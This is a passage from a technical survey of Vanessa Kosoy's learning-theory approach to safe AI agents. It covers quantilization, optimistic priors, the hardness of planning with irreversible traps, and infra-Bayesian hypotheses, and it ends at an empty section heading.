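Kosoy proposed such *bootstrapping* as an answer to the regress. An individual gets a baseline from other people. Human civilisation gets its baseline partly from instinct and partly from the fact that random actions seldom do global damage, which also gives evolution a baseline. An AI could get one by imitating people.

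The best-known method of this kind is *quantilization*, which Taylor introduced in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was designed for goals that leave something out. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. Each of these actions becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so k = 1/q. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base policy might take.

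Taylor proved that no other method earns more expected reward under the same limit k. The agent does best by raising the probability of the highest-ranked action as far as the limit allows, then doing the same for the next one, until it has used up all the probability. *When to use quantilization* explains that varying the limit therefore gives the best available trade-offs between reward and guaranteed safety.

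The reward lost to the limit depends on how rare good actions are. If the base policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, imitation earns 0.5 on average, a quantilizer with k = 10 earns 0.95, and one with k = 1,000 earns 0.9995. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 adds about 0.05 to the average reward but makes the bound on risk 100 times as large.

The safety guarantee is much weaker for tasks at which the base policy rarely succeeds. If the base policy succeeds with probability s and falls into a trap with probability e, an agent limited to a factor of k succeeds with probability at most ks. To succeed reliably, it needs k to be about 1/s, and the bound on its risk is then e/s. With e = 0.000001 and s = 0.01, this is 0.0001. But if the base policy succeeds only one time in a million, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee. The method therefore can't ensure safety on any task at which the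 base policy succeeds no more often than it falls into traps.

The risk also accumulates over many plans. The limit has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that doubles the probability of each of ten successive choices makes the full sequence 1,024 times as likely. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* warns that repeated quantilization can in this way produce an agent that combines human-like behaviours for its own purposes.

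Kosoy's extension of quantilization to MDPs deals with this by comparing how much time two policies spend in each state. Time here means discounted time, so early visits count more. The agent maximises

average reward − η × the largest ratio of time spent in a state under the new policy to time spent there under the base policy.

The second term protects against a hidden penalty. An imaginary opponent may attach penalties to states, as long as the base policy's average penalty is at most 1, and η sets how much these penalties matter. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 30%. The opponent can put a penalty of 100 on that state, which gives the base policy an average penalty of 1 and the new policy an average of 30. With η = 0.01, the new policy's average reward must be at least 0.29 higher than the base policy's for it to be worth choosing.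 The new policy can never enter a state that the base policy never visits, because the ratio of the time they spend there would be infinite.

This rule is a form of maximin, but it is roughly no harder to compute than ordinary planning. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that when the MDP is known, an algorithm can find an exactly optimal policy of this kind in polynomial time. For unknown environments, Kosoy planned to let an advisor supply the base policy and expected a regret bound with an extra term for the rate at which the advisor falls into traps. Regret would then be measured against the best policy that stays close to the advisor's, not the best policy overall.

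### Optimism as a rule

Another approach is to make the agent assume that the world is favourable. In 2015, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published a study of agents that are optimistic in the same way as UCRL2, but in general environments. If such an agent has finitely many hypotheses, all deterministic, overly optimistic ones can mislead it only finitely many times. But if the environment contains traps, a single such error can do permanent harm.

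In 2018 Kosoy sketched an *optimistic prior*, which lowers the probability of environments where the agent would do badly. In simplified form, the probability of an environment μ is proportional to

ξ₀(μ) × e^(−β × the agent's regret in μ),

where ξ₀ is an ordinary simplicity prior and β measures the strength of the optimism. The agent in the formula is one that maximises its average reward under the new prior, apart from some random errors. The prior and the policy therefore depend on each other, and one has to look for a pair that fits together. The errors shift the prior towards forgiving worlds, since a slip costs little where the agent can recover and a great deal where it can't.

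Kosoy meant this to help with the nuclear war example. A policy of keeping the peace has high regret under the hypothesis that war is good, which makes that hypothesis even less probable.

The formula can have more than one consistent solution, as the two-button example shows. Suppose ξ₀ gives the A-world a probability of 0.9, β is 3, and we ignore the random errors. If the agent presses A, its regret is 0 in the A-world and 1 in the B-world, so the optimistic prior lowers the B-world's probability from 10% to about 0.6%, which makes pressing A clearly right. If the agent presses B, the prior lowers the A-world's probability instead, and the B-world's rises to about 69%, which makes pressing B right. Kosoy considered keeping only the most efficient solutions, which would select pressing A here, but with even odds in ξ₀ nothing would decide between the two.

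Taylor objected that such an agent assumes without reason that its environment is favourable, when it should expect this only in the specific ways that its knowledge supports. The objection seems right, because if an agent plans an experiment that might destroy the world, its regret is highest in exactly the worlds where the experiment is fatal, and the prior gives those worlds less weight only because the agent has made the plan.

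Kosoy later suggested a more careful rule, under which an agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. Such an agent would try an unknown arm of a bandit but would not pull an untested lever that might lead to Hell.

### What survivors can infer

Kosoy argued that optimism has a good track record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Later, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and some people worried about the RHIC particle collider. By then, physicists knew enough to point to specific dangers. This is what we would expect if the layered hypothesis were true.

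But nobody can look back on a track record that includes the end of the world. If there are 1,000 safe worlds and 1,000 dangerous ones, and each dangerous world has an even chance of destroying itself before anyone asks how safe it is, then about 1,500 worlds survive, all with the same clean record. Inhabitants who estimate the rate of global disasters by counting past ones will all get zero, even though about 500 of the surviving worlds are dangerous. The same applies to Kosoy's remark about genes, since nobody would be there to ask the question if a gene had destroyed all life.

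Survival can still be evidence that a world is safe. Half of all worlds were safe at the start, and two thirds of the surviving worlds are, so someone who began with even odds of safety could move to two to one. Some philosophers would object even to this update, because observers were bound to find that they had survived. On either view, a clean record is much weaker evidence of a favourable environment than it looks.

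This matters for bootstrapping, because the bound k × e is only as accurate as the estimate of e. If a trap kills one person or ruins one village, others can count the cases. An observer would need about three million trials without such a disaster to be 95% confident that a base policy's chance of causing one is no higher than one in a million per trial. But no one can record a case of a trap that kills everyone, so an estimate of e has to come from near misses, smaller disasters and an understanding of the physics.

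## Bayes-optimality and learnability when traps are allowed, since 2018

Instead of assuming a favourable world, Taylor proposed dropping the guarantee and asking only that an agent be Bayes-optimal. This standard still makes sense when there are traps, but meeting it requires computing the Bayes-optimal policy. In 2018 Kosoy asked how hard this computation becomes when some mistakes are permanent.

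Kosoy asked whether an efficient algorithm can find a nearly Bayes-optimal policy when the prior is an explicit list of N small MDPs with a probability for each. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Earlier hardness results left this open because they ruled out only exactly optimal planning, and only for MDPs that involve chance. An answer on a forum for theoretical computer scientists more or less settled the question. Even if every MDP on the list is deterministic, finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose value falls short of the optimum by much less than 1/N. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve one.

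### Planning as a logic puzzle

One proof starts from *3-SAT*, a standard NP-hard puzzle. It has a number of variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Three steps turn any such puzzle into a list of MDPs:

1. Build a corridor with one room per variable. In each room the agent chooses "true" or "false".
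2. Make one hypothesis for each clause, all equally likely. In that clause's world, a choice that satisfies the clause leads straight to Heaven, and any other choice leads to the next room.
3. Put Hell after the last room.

The agent sees which room it is in, and under a given deterministic policy there is only one way to arrive in a room without having reached Heaven. The policy therefore amounts to one choice per room, which assigns a value to each variable. A patient agent's average value is the share of clauses that these values satisfy. With N clauses, this is 1 if the values solve the puzzle and at most 1 − 1/N if they don't, so an algorithm that could efficiently plan to within 1/N could also efficiently solve 3-SAT. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives 400 MDPs with 102 states each, and about 10³⁰ policies.

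The corridor also shows that deciding whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard. An agent that knew the clause could always reach Heaven, so Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when some assignment of values satisfies all the clauses.

Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, also encodes 3-SAT clauses as small MDPs, but uses the stronger result that it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses, even when all of them can be satisfied together. Brown's policies may depend only on the current state and the step number, but this restriction makes no difference in the corridor, since an agent that hasn't reached Heaven has observed nothing else. If each clause mentions three different variables, an agent that tosses a fair coin in every room reaches Heaven with probability 7/8 in each world. So in the worst case no efficient planner can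 do noticeably better than tossing a coin in every room.

Other corridors are much worse. Suppose there are N guests, some pairs of whom are enemies, and one equally likely world for each guest. Every room belongs to a pair of enemies and has one button for each of them. In a given guest's world, the agent must press that guest's button wherever it appears, or it goes to Hell. In the other rooms both buttons are harmless, and the agent reaches Heaven after the last room. A policy can't succeed in both enemies' worlds, because they require different buttons in the room the enemies share. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore succeeds in the worlds of the largest group of guests with no enemies among them. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to guarantee a group even 1/N^0.99 times as large as the largest one. A planner can always get 1/N of the Bayes-optimal value by choosing the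 hypothesis with the highest product of probability and best achievable value, and acting as if it were true. In the worst case, an efficient planner can guarantee hardly more than that.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) contains an older theorem of this kind, about agents that observe nothing. No efficient algorithm can guarantee them any fixed share of the best value unless every NP problem has an efficient solution. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. A list of MDPs with a prior is a single environment with a hidden state, namely which MDP is the true one. If nothing in such an environment is random except the starting state, planning over a limited number of steps is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard but with solutions that are easy to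 check. If other parts can be random too, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder. Bovy and colleagues also prove that the deterministic problem stays NP-complete if the agent maximises its value in the worst environment (maximin) instead of its average value, so computational difficulty is no reason to prefer maximin here.

### The same corridor without a trap

Suppose Hell had a door back to the first room. An agent that chose its actions by tossing coins would then need 8/7 passes on average to reach Heaven. With 100 rooms, that is at most about 115 steps, or around 0.01% of a million-step horizon. The logic puzzle would be as hard as before, but solving it would save the agent only those few steps.

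PSRL runs in polynomial time on an explicit list of MDPs, and if none of them contains a trap, its average value approaches the Bayes-optimal value as the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy's bound for delegative learning grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, and two later essays use finer measures of what an agent has to learn. *Entropic Regret I* combines a measure of dimension with the entropy of the prior, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify the true hypothesis. It covers deterministic MDPs, and *Dimensional regret without resets* covers stochastic ones, but both exclude traps.

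Asmuth and Littman (2011) explain that an agent can plan in a larger MDP whose states include its beliefs, though the number of these states grows exponentially with the length of the history. Kolter and Ng (2009) nevertheless gave a simple algorithm that comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. Their result is consistent with the hardness theorem because the guarantee, like the gap in asymptotic optimality, does not count what the agent has already lost. In the corridor, the agent's outcome is decided within those polynomially many steps.

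Brunskill (2012) found that one can efficiently compute the Bayes-optimal policy for many problems with a finite list of possible worlds, and that this policy clearly outperformed a leading alternative in experiments. This is compatible with the NP-hardness theorem, which concerns the worst-case lists and so is weak evidence about how hard the computation is for any particular prior.

### Dividing a prior into hypotheses

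Computing power aside, a prior with traps is usually unlearnable. Kosoy noticed that this depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses.

Suppose the agent faces the two buttons again, but Heaven now contains two levers. The agent pulls one lever at every step there. One lever always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives 0. The four combinations of correct button and correct lever are equally likely. The best policy is to press either button, try a lever in Heaven, and switch levers if the first gives 0. If the press itself takes no time, the value of this policy is 1/2 − (1 − γ)/4, because the agent reaches Heaven half the time and wastes one pull in half of those cases.

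With four hypotheses, an agent that knew the true one would have a value of 1, so Bayesian regret stays near 1/2 at every γ. If the button is instead a fair coin inside the environment, the only hypotheses are "lever 1 pays" and "lever 2 pays". Knowing which is true doesn't help with the button, so the best value under each is 1/2. Regret is then (1 − γ)/4, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The figures for γ = 0.99 are as follows.

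| What counts as a hypothesis | Average best value if the agent knew it | Value of the best policy | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button and lever | 1 | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |
| Button only | 0.995 | 0.4975 | 0.4975 |
| Lever only | 0.5 | 0.4975 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing | 0.4975 | 0.4975 | 0 |

The agent's experience and its best policy are identical in all four rows. In general, let ζ be the prior over hypotheses h, let ρ(h) be the environment that h stands for, and let ζ⋆ be the mixture of all these environments, weighted by ζ. If V*(μ) is the highest value any policy can achieve in μ, a Bayes-optimal agent has a Bayesian regret of

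Σ ζ(h) · V*(ρ(h)) − V*(ζ⋆).

The first term depends on both the mixture and its division into hypotheses, while the second depends only on the mixture. The difference between them is the value to the agent of learning the true hypothesis before it starts. A division is learnable if this difference goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Merging hypotheses never increases the difference, and merging them all reduces it to zero.

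This redefines learnability more than it restores it. The agent still goes to Hell half the time, and its low regret under "lever 1 pays" is an average over a coin flip whose outcome is already fixed in the actual world. If any division of the prior is allowed, every prior is learnable, because all its hypotheses can be merged into one. The new definition still helps separate what an agent can learn in time from what it can't. Kosoy expects a typical prior to have many learnable divisions, each capturing some of the information the agent can obtain.

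In a second example of Kosoy's, which contains no trap, a terminal gives a reward only after the agent enters a 20-bit password, and a wrong entry sends the agent back to the start. Specifying the password takes only about 20 bits, but finding it takes about half a million attempts on average, or about ten million steps. No regret bound polynomial in the description length and the diameter can cover such terminals in general. If the password is treated as a matter of chance, an agent with a horizon of a thousand steps has almost no regret for failing to guess it.

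To make the division less arbitrary, Kosoy suggests borrowing the idea of *sophistication* from algorithmic statistics. A program and its input can together describe any object. The object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program among the descriptions that are nearly as short as possible. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits but very little sophistication, because the program only has to copy its input. In Kosoy's proposal, the program would represent what the agent should learn, and the input would count as chance. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound along these lines but hasn't proved one.

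Machine-learning researchers draw a similar line between *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it wouldn't. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers measure the two in several incompatible ways because the distinction itself is too simple. The buttons illustrate the problem. A single press removes all uncertainty about them, so that uncertainty is epistemic by the usual definition. The only reason to group it with chance is that the agent can no longer use what it has learned.

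### What a guarantee was for

Kosoy lists three motives for wanting a frequentist guarantee and answers each separately. One is to measure how much data learning takes. Divisions of the prior can provide this measure, but an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy can't, because even an agent with unlimited computing power needs data. In the example with the levers, one pull is enough to learn everything learnable. Another motive is the argument from evolution, and Kosoy's answer is to start from a safe baseline policy.

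The remaining motive is safety. Someone about to switch on a powerful agent wants some assurance that it won't do harm, and here Kosoy proposes a *subjective regret bound*. Let U be the environment as the agent's user believes it to be, with all the user's uncertainty mixed in. The subjective regret of a policy π is

V*(U) − V(π, U).

Regret here is the best value achievable according to the user's beliefs, minus the value the user would expect from the agent. The agent doesn't know those beliefs at the start, so a useful bound has to hold for every user in some class.

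If the user gives the A-world a probability of 0.9, the best value in U is 0.9. An agent that asks the user and presses A has no subjective regret, while one that tosses a coin has a subjective regret of 0.4. In the B-world, the first agent still ends up in Hell. The bound guarantees that the user could not have chosen a much better policy given what they know. Kosoy's 2017 result about advisors who are themselves uncertain gave the same kind of guarantee.

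Users don't have a fixed prior, though, and they change their minds in ways that don't follow Bayes' rule. Kosoy therefore treats the user after each possible history as a separate player in a game, with the beliefs and goals the user has at that moment. Kosoy also points out a more worrying weakness, which is that the bound assumes the agent can model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex for the agent, the bound guarantees nothing, and the agent may already be capable of a catastrophe that it doesn't understand the user well enough to avoid.

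### Ways to plan around traps

According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, learning theory has no good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps. The existing proposals are mostly sketches.

Kosoy would like an efficient algorithm that guarantees some share of the Bayes-optimal value, with a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more. It should also have nearly optimal regret when there are no traps, and lose only a little when the traps are small. For arbitrary lists, the corridor with the guests leaves little room for the first of these wishes, since the best guaranteed share is close to 1/N. Another idea is to measure progress from a baseline policy π₀ to the Bayes-optimal policy π*, as

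(value of π − value of π₀) / (value of π* − value of π₀).

This doesn't help in the worst case either. In the 3-SAT corridor, finding a baseline that reaches Heaven in 7/8 of the worlds is easy, but also reaching it in any fixed share of the remaining 1/8 is NP-hard. A useful approximation has to exploit some structure in the prior.

In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) look for such structure in the agent's beliefs. They measure how hard it is, in the worst case, for the agent to gather the information that settles its uncertainty, and they make planning tractable by grouping belief states together. When traps are allowed, the harm the agent may suffer while gathering that information also matters.

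*Metacognitive agents*, another of Kosoy's proposals, look for structure by running programs, which Kosoy assumes is mostly harmless. In the simplest version, the agent has an efficient program for calculating the probability of the next observation after any history. One learning algorithm searches this program's behaviour for regularities, such as a rule that marks certain actions as safe. The agent can try any action during this search because it happens in simulation. A second algorithm uses the regularities to choose real actions.

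Suppose each of the 400 clauses in the corridor happens to require at least one variable to be true. The agent could discover in simulation that choosing "true" everywhere never leads to Hell, and could then walk through the real corridor without solving the puzzle in general. If there is no such pattern, it is no better off than before. Kosoy would have the agent repeat the search as its beliefs change, so that it can use a pattern as soon as one appears. A possible starting point is the theory of learning finite-state machines, where efficient algorithms exist if the learner can test individual inputs and get a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong. The agent can test inputs by running a program, but counterexamples are harder to get. They might come from plans that do worse than the agent's model predicted.

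The *expanding safety envelope* is more definite. For a finite list of MDPs, Kosoy attaches to each hypothesis a set of actions that are safe under it, including at least one optimal action in every state. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The agent acts at random among the actions that are safe under every hypothesis still in play. If there are none, the procedure has failed.
2. It eventually settles into some set of states and learns how its safe actions work there.
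3. It drops the hypotheses that don't fit, which may make further actions safe under all the rest.
4. It repeats this until it can find an optimal policy or the set of safe actions stops growing.

Checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard. One can efficiently check whether this procedure succeeds, but it misses some learnable priors, and its success depends on which safe actions the lists include. Take a corridor with two clauses, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃ is true" and "x₁ or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". An agent that chooses "true" in the first room reaches Heaven in both worlds. "False" is also safe there, since the agent can still choose "true" in the second room. If the lists include every safe action, the agent has a 1/4 chance of choosing "false" in both of the first two rooms, and then each choice in the third room is fatal in one of the two worlds. If the lists include only "true" for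 the first room, the procedure succeeds.

Kosoy leaves open what regret bounds hold when the procedure succeeds, and whether one can efficiently find the most probable set of hypotheses for which it succeeds. The approach might also help with mistakes that lose a lot of reward but are reversible. The usual regret bounds grow with the diameter or a similar measure of the worst possible mistake, even if the agent could easily have learned to avoid that mistake. An agent that treats such a mistake as a trap, avoiding it until there is evidence that it is safe, might have a bound that depends only on the mistakes it has to risk.

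## Guarantees against the worst of a set of environments, since 2018

Most of the guarantees above assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This is hardly possible for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and often other agents just as complex, and an agent can't hold a complete model of something bigger than itself. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents dogmatically believe the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are.

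### When the truth is not on the list

Leaving the truth out of an agent's hypotheses is sometimes harmless, but not always. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that assumes a sequence of heads and tails comes from tossing a biased coin, and estimates the bias. If the sequence alternates, the agent's probability of heads settles at 1/2, which is wrong but reasonable. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each long block, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear at all in the next block.

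In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the subject under Kosoy, shows that low regret on every listed hypothesis guarantees little about regret in other environments. Suppose all of an agent's hypotheses are bandits, and as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, its policy is to take an action that needlessly lowers its reward. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the bad action only twice on average. Its regret is negligible in every bandit on the list. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever. Adding alternating worlds to the list does not solve this, because the same problem arises with some other pattern.

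Bayes-optimal agents can fail too. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long reward will follow if the agent keeps taking a low-reward action until a certain step. The promise is false, and a new one with a later date replaces it. If the agent's prior makes honest messages the most likely explanation for seeing any messages at all, the agent complies for a sizeable share of its life. Its hypotheses contain no traps, and it could learn any of them, but they don't include an environment that keeps sending false promises.

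A simplicity prior may prevent some of these failures. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's predictor has no hypothesis that matches such a sequence, yet it learns to predict the even bits. The theorem covers only prediction, and the predictor is uncomputable.

### Sets as hypotheses

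*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, gives an agent hypotheses that can describe only part of its environment, much as people learn that a hot stove burns without having a theory of everything else. Each hypothesis, called a *law*, is a set of environments. The law "every even bit is 1" contains every environment in which that is true, whatever the odd bits are, and assigns no probabilities to these environments. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities *Knightian*, after Frank Knight.

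The value of a policy under a law is its value in the worst environment the law allows. For a single law Λ, the agent follows the maximin rule and chooses the policy π for which

min over μ in Λ of V(π, μ)

is highest. The *infra-Bayesian regret* of a policy under Λ is the highest value that any policy can guarantee over Λ, minus the value that this policy guarantees. If the true environment belongs to Λ and the regret is small, the agent gets at least nearly the best guaranteed value, even though it has no complete description of the environment it is in.

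Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. An agent called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and picks one to ask. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Omega is a good predictor and, whenever it can, asks a question that the player will get wrong. The player would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so the bet loses 47.5 cents on average. A Bayesian who treats Omega's choice as irrelevant expects to gain 5 cents. An agent whose law allows every way Omega might choose finds that no bet has a positive guaranteed value and declines. If Omega instead chose at random, this agent would give up 5 cents a round on average.

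The definition of a learnable class carries over, with laws in place of environments and infra-Bayesian regret in place of ordinary regret. Matolcsi proves that laws about bandits are learnable. Such a law may, for instance, specify only that an arm's chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and allow that chance to change from round to round within the range. The agent plays the arm with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Suppose the arm with the best guarantee has an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. In the long run its observed average can't stay below 0.4, so the agent leaves any other arm whose average stays below 0.4.

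*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends one of the most general theories of regret bounds to hypotheses of this kind, though its bounds are somewhat less tight than the originals.

### A prior over sets and how to update it

An agent that applied maximin to everything it could imagine would have no reason to do anything, since some imaginable environment punishes every action. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore have a prior over laws. If ζ(Λ) is the probability of law Λ, the agent maximises

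Σ ζ(Λ) · min over μ in Λ of V(π, μ).

It averages over laws and assumes the worst case only within each law. A law that allows anything has a guaranteed value of 0 under every policy, so it does not affect the choice of policy.

Suppose that steady work gives a reward of 0.5 per step and there is an untested lever. The agent gives probability 0.7 to a law under which the lever leads to Heaven, and 0.3 to a law under which work gives the same reward as before but anything may happen after the lever is pulled. The worst case under the second law is 0, so pulling the lever scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the agent pulls it. If the probabilities were swapped, pulling would score 0.3 and the agent would keep working. The risks the agent takes still depend on its prior, as they do for AIXI.

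Updating a set of environments is harder than updating a single distribution. An agent that updates each environment separately and then plans for the worst one that remains can abandon a good plan. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is in X or Y, and someone tosses a fair coin. After tails, the agent has no choice to make and gets a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y. After heads, it can act boldly, which gives 0 in X and 1 in Y, or cautiously, which gives 0.4 in both.

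| Plan for heads | Value in X before the toss | Value in Y before the toss | Guaranteed before the toss | Guaranteed after heads, if tails is forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Before the coin toss, the bold plan is better because it yields a reward in the world where tails would have yielded none. If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about tails, it switches to the cautious plan.

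Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents the switch by attaching two numbers to each environment. One is a weight, which falls if the observation was unlikely in that environment. The other is an offset, which is the value the agent would have received on the branches that didn't happen. Here the offset is 0.5 in X and 0 in Y, and adding it back gives the same comparison as before the toss. Because the offset depends on the rewards, the way an agent updates its beliefs under this rule depends on what it wants.

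When each law contains a single environment, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type. They checked the reduction on four two-armed bandits, where the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when given a single environment mixture instead of a set.

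### The two buttons again

Grouping environments into sets does not remove traps. Suppose one law contains every environment in which button A leads to Heaven and button B to Hell, with everything else left open, and a second law contains those with the buttons swapped. Under each law, some policy guarantees a value of 1. But both laws include environments where nothing in the room indicates which button is which, so every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 under one of them, as with the original two worlds. Matolcsi makes the same point more briefly by noting that a single environment already counts as a law. He calls traps a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve.

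One could put both button worlds into a single law. A fair coin toss then guarantees 1/2 and no policy guarantees more, so the agent's regret is zero, even though it still goes to Hell half the time. This is the same relabelling as merging all the hypotheses in a prior.

The main positive theorem for laws with states also assumes that the agent can recover. Matolcsi reports Kosoy's result that a class of laws with finitely many states is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever the environment does within the law. This condition is stronger than a finite diameter in one MDP. If a law requires only that Hell's door opens with some probability between 0 and 1, the door never opens in the worst environment it allows.

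Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also uses maximin and does avoid traps, but only with a mentor's help and assuming the true environment is among its hypotheses.

The worst case also covers only the environments the designer put in the set. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the maximin rule, makes this point with two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. The agent doesn't know which box it has and assigns no probabilities to the boxes. In the first box, drawer A loses $1,000 with probability 99% and otherwise gains $99,300, for an average gain of $3, while drawer B gives $2. In the second box, drawer A has similar odds and an average gain of $5, while drawer B gives $10. The lowest average gain across the two boxes is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the maximin agent opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000.

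A defender could add environments with different odds to the set, and drawer B would then be the better choice. The agent would be safer because someone had thought to doubt the odds.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Infra-Bayesian regret differs from the regret in the minimax-regret rule, which compares the agent in each environment with the best policy for that environment. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent's guarantee over a law with the best guarantee any policy achieves, so every environment in the law has the same benchmark. Minimising it for a single law is therefore the same as maximin.

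One test by Aryal and colleagues shows the difference. Arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses both probabilities anew each round. A maximin agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its ordinary regret can be as high as 0.3 per round, when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. Always pulling arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5, and the maximin agent came out ahead in that comparison. An agent following minimax regret would pull arm 2 with probability 0.625, and its regret would never exceed 0.1875, provided the process can't foresee its random choices. Its guaranteed average reward would be lower, about 0.36.

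Vinayak Pathak proposed keeping ordinary regret and using sets only for the prior, so that the agent minimises its highest Bayesian regret across a set of priors over environments. This is Bayesian regret if the set contains one prior and worst-case regret if it contains all of them. Kosoy answered that the proposal doesn't help when the true environment is not among those the agent considers. The even-bits law shows why it is too demanding to compare an agent with the best policy for the true environment. That policy would predict every odd bit, while an agent facing arbitrary odd bits can do no better than guess. With a reward of 1 per correct prediction, the agent's worst-case regret never falls below 1/4 per step. Its infra-Bayesian regret can go to zero, because no policy can guarantee a higher reward than the agent does.

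### The hot stove

Matolcsi doubts that the new guarantees achieve as much as the stove example suggests. Suppose we count losses instead of rewards, with a loss of 1 for a bad observation, 0 for a good one, and an extra 0.1 for a foolish action. The agent again acts foolishly for as long as good and bad observations alternate. If it knows nothing about the environment, the worst case is a bad observation at every step, which gives a loss of 1 per step. When observations alternate, the average loss is only 0.6 per step, even with the foolish actions. Those actions therefore don't affect the worst case, so the agent can have low regret and still act foolishly when observations alternate.

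More informative laws do rule out some flaws. Suppose the bad observations come exactly at the square-free steps, those whose numbers aren't divisible by any square above 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). These are about 60.8% of all steps. Under a simple law, steps divisible by 4 or 9 are good and the rest can be good or bad. In the worst case this law allows, a sensible agent loses 2/3 per step. An agent that acted foolishly on the square-free pattern, which the law also allows, would lose 0.608 + 0.1, or about 0.708 per step. Its regret would be at least 0.04 per step, so a learning algorithm that covers this law can't have the flaw. A law can therefore rule out a flaw without describing the whole pattern, as long as it comes close.

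Matolcsi objects that an agent may often lack such a law. An agent might have learned that the stove burns and explain everything else by assuming the worst. If the rain then stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its laws accounts for so much good luck, its guarantee no longer applies to the stove. One remedy would be a law under which the stove burns and everything else causes at most a certain average loss. But a law about averages over fixed periods fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A law about the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on γ, and laws of that type can make a class unlearnable. For example, if a stove might turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its expected lifetime, the agent could find out only by letting itself be burned for that long.

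Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances for reasons that looked silly to others. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already touched the stove many times, and that a change in the weather is no reason to try again. Kosoy then pointed out that a regret bound allows the behaviour but does not require it. A natural algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so.

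Kosoy also looked for a stricter requirement that would forbid it outright. One candidate required the agent to converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. Kosoy withdrew this after noticing that an environment can satisfy two laws at once, one more detailed than the other, with no policy optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never finish learning that the stove always burns, and may have to keep testing it. Repeated tests are tolerable for a stove, but if the same reasoning applied to a lever that might lead to Hell, the agent would eventually pull it.

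Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees proved so far are weak but better than the classical ones, which require the agent's hypotheses to include a full description of the true environment. He doubts that researchers can determine from theory which laws are both detailed enough to be useful and small enough for a real agent. Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that a rich and workable prior exists, and cites the wide abilities of deep learning as evidence.

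### The trap-bandit experiment

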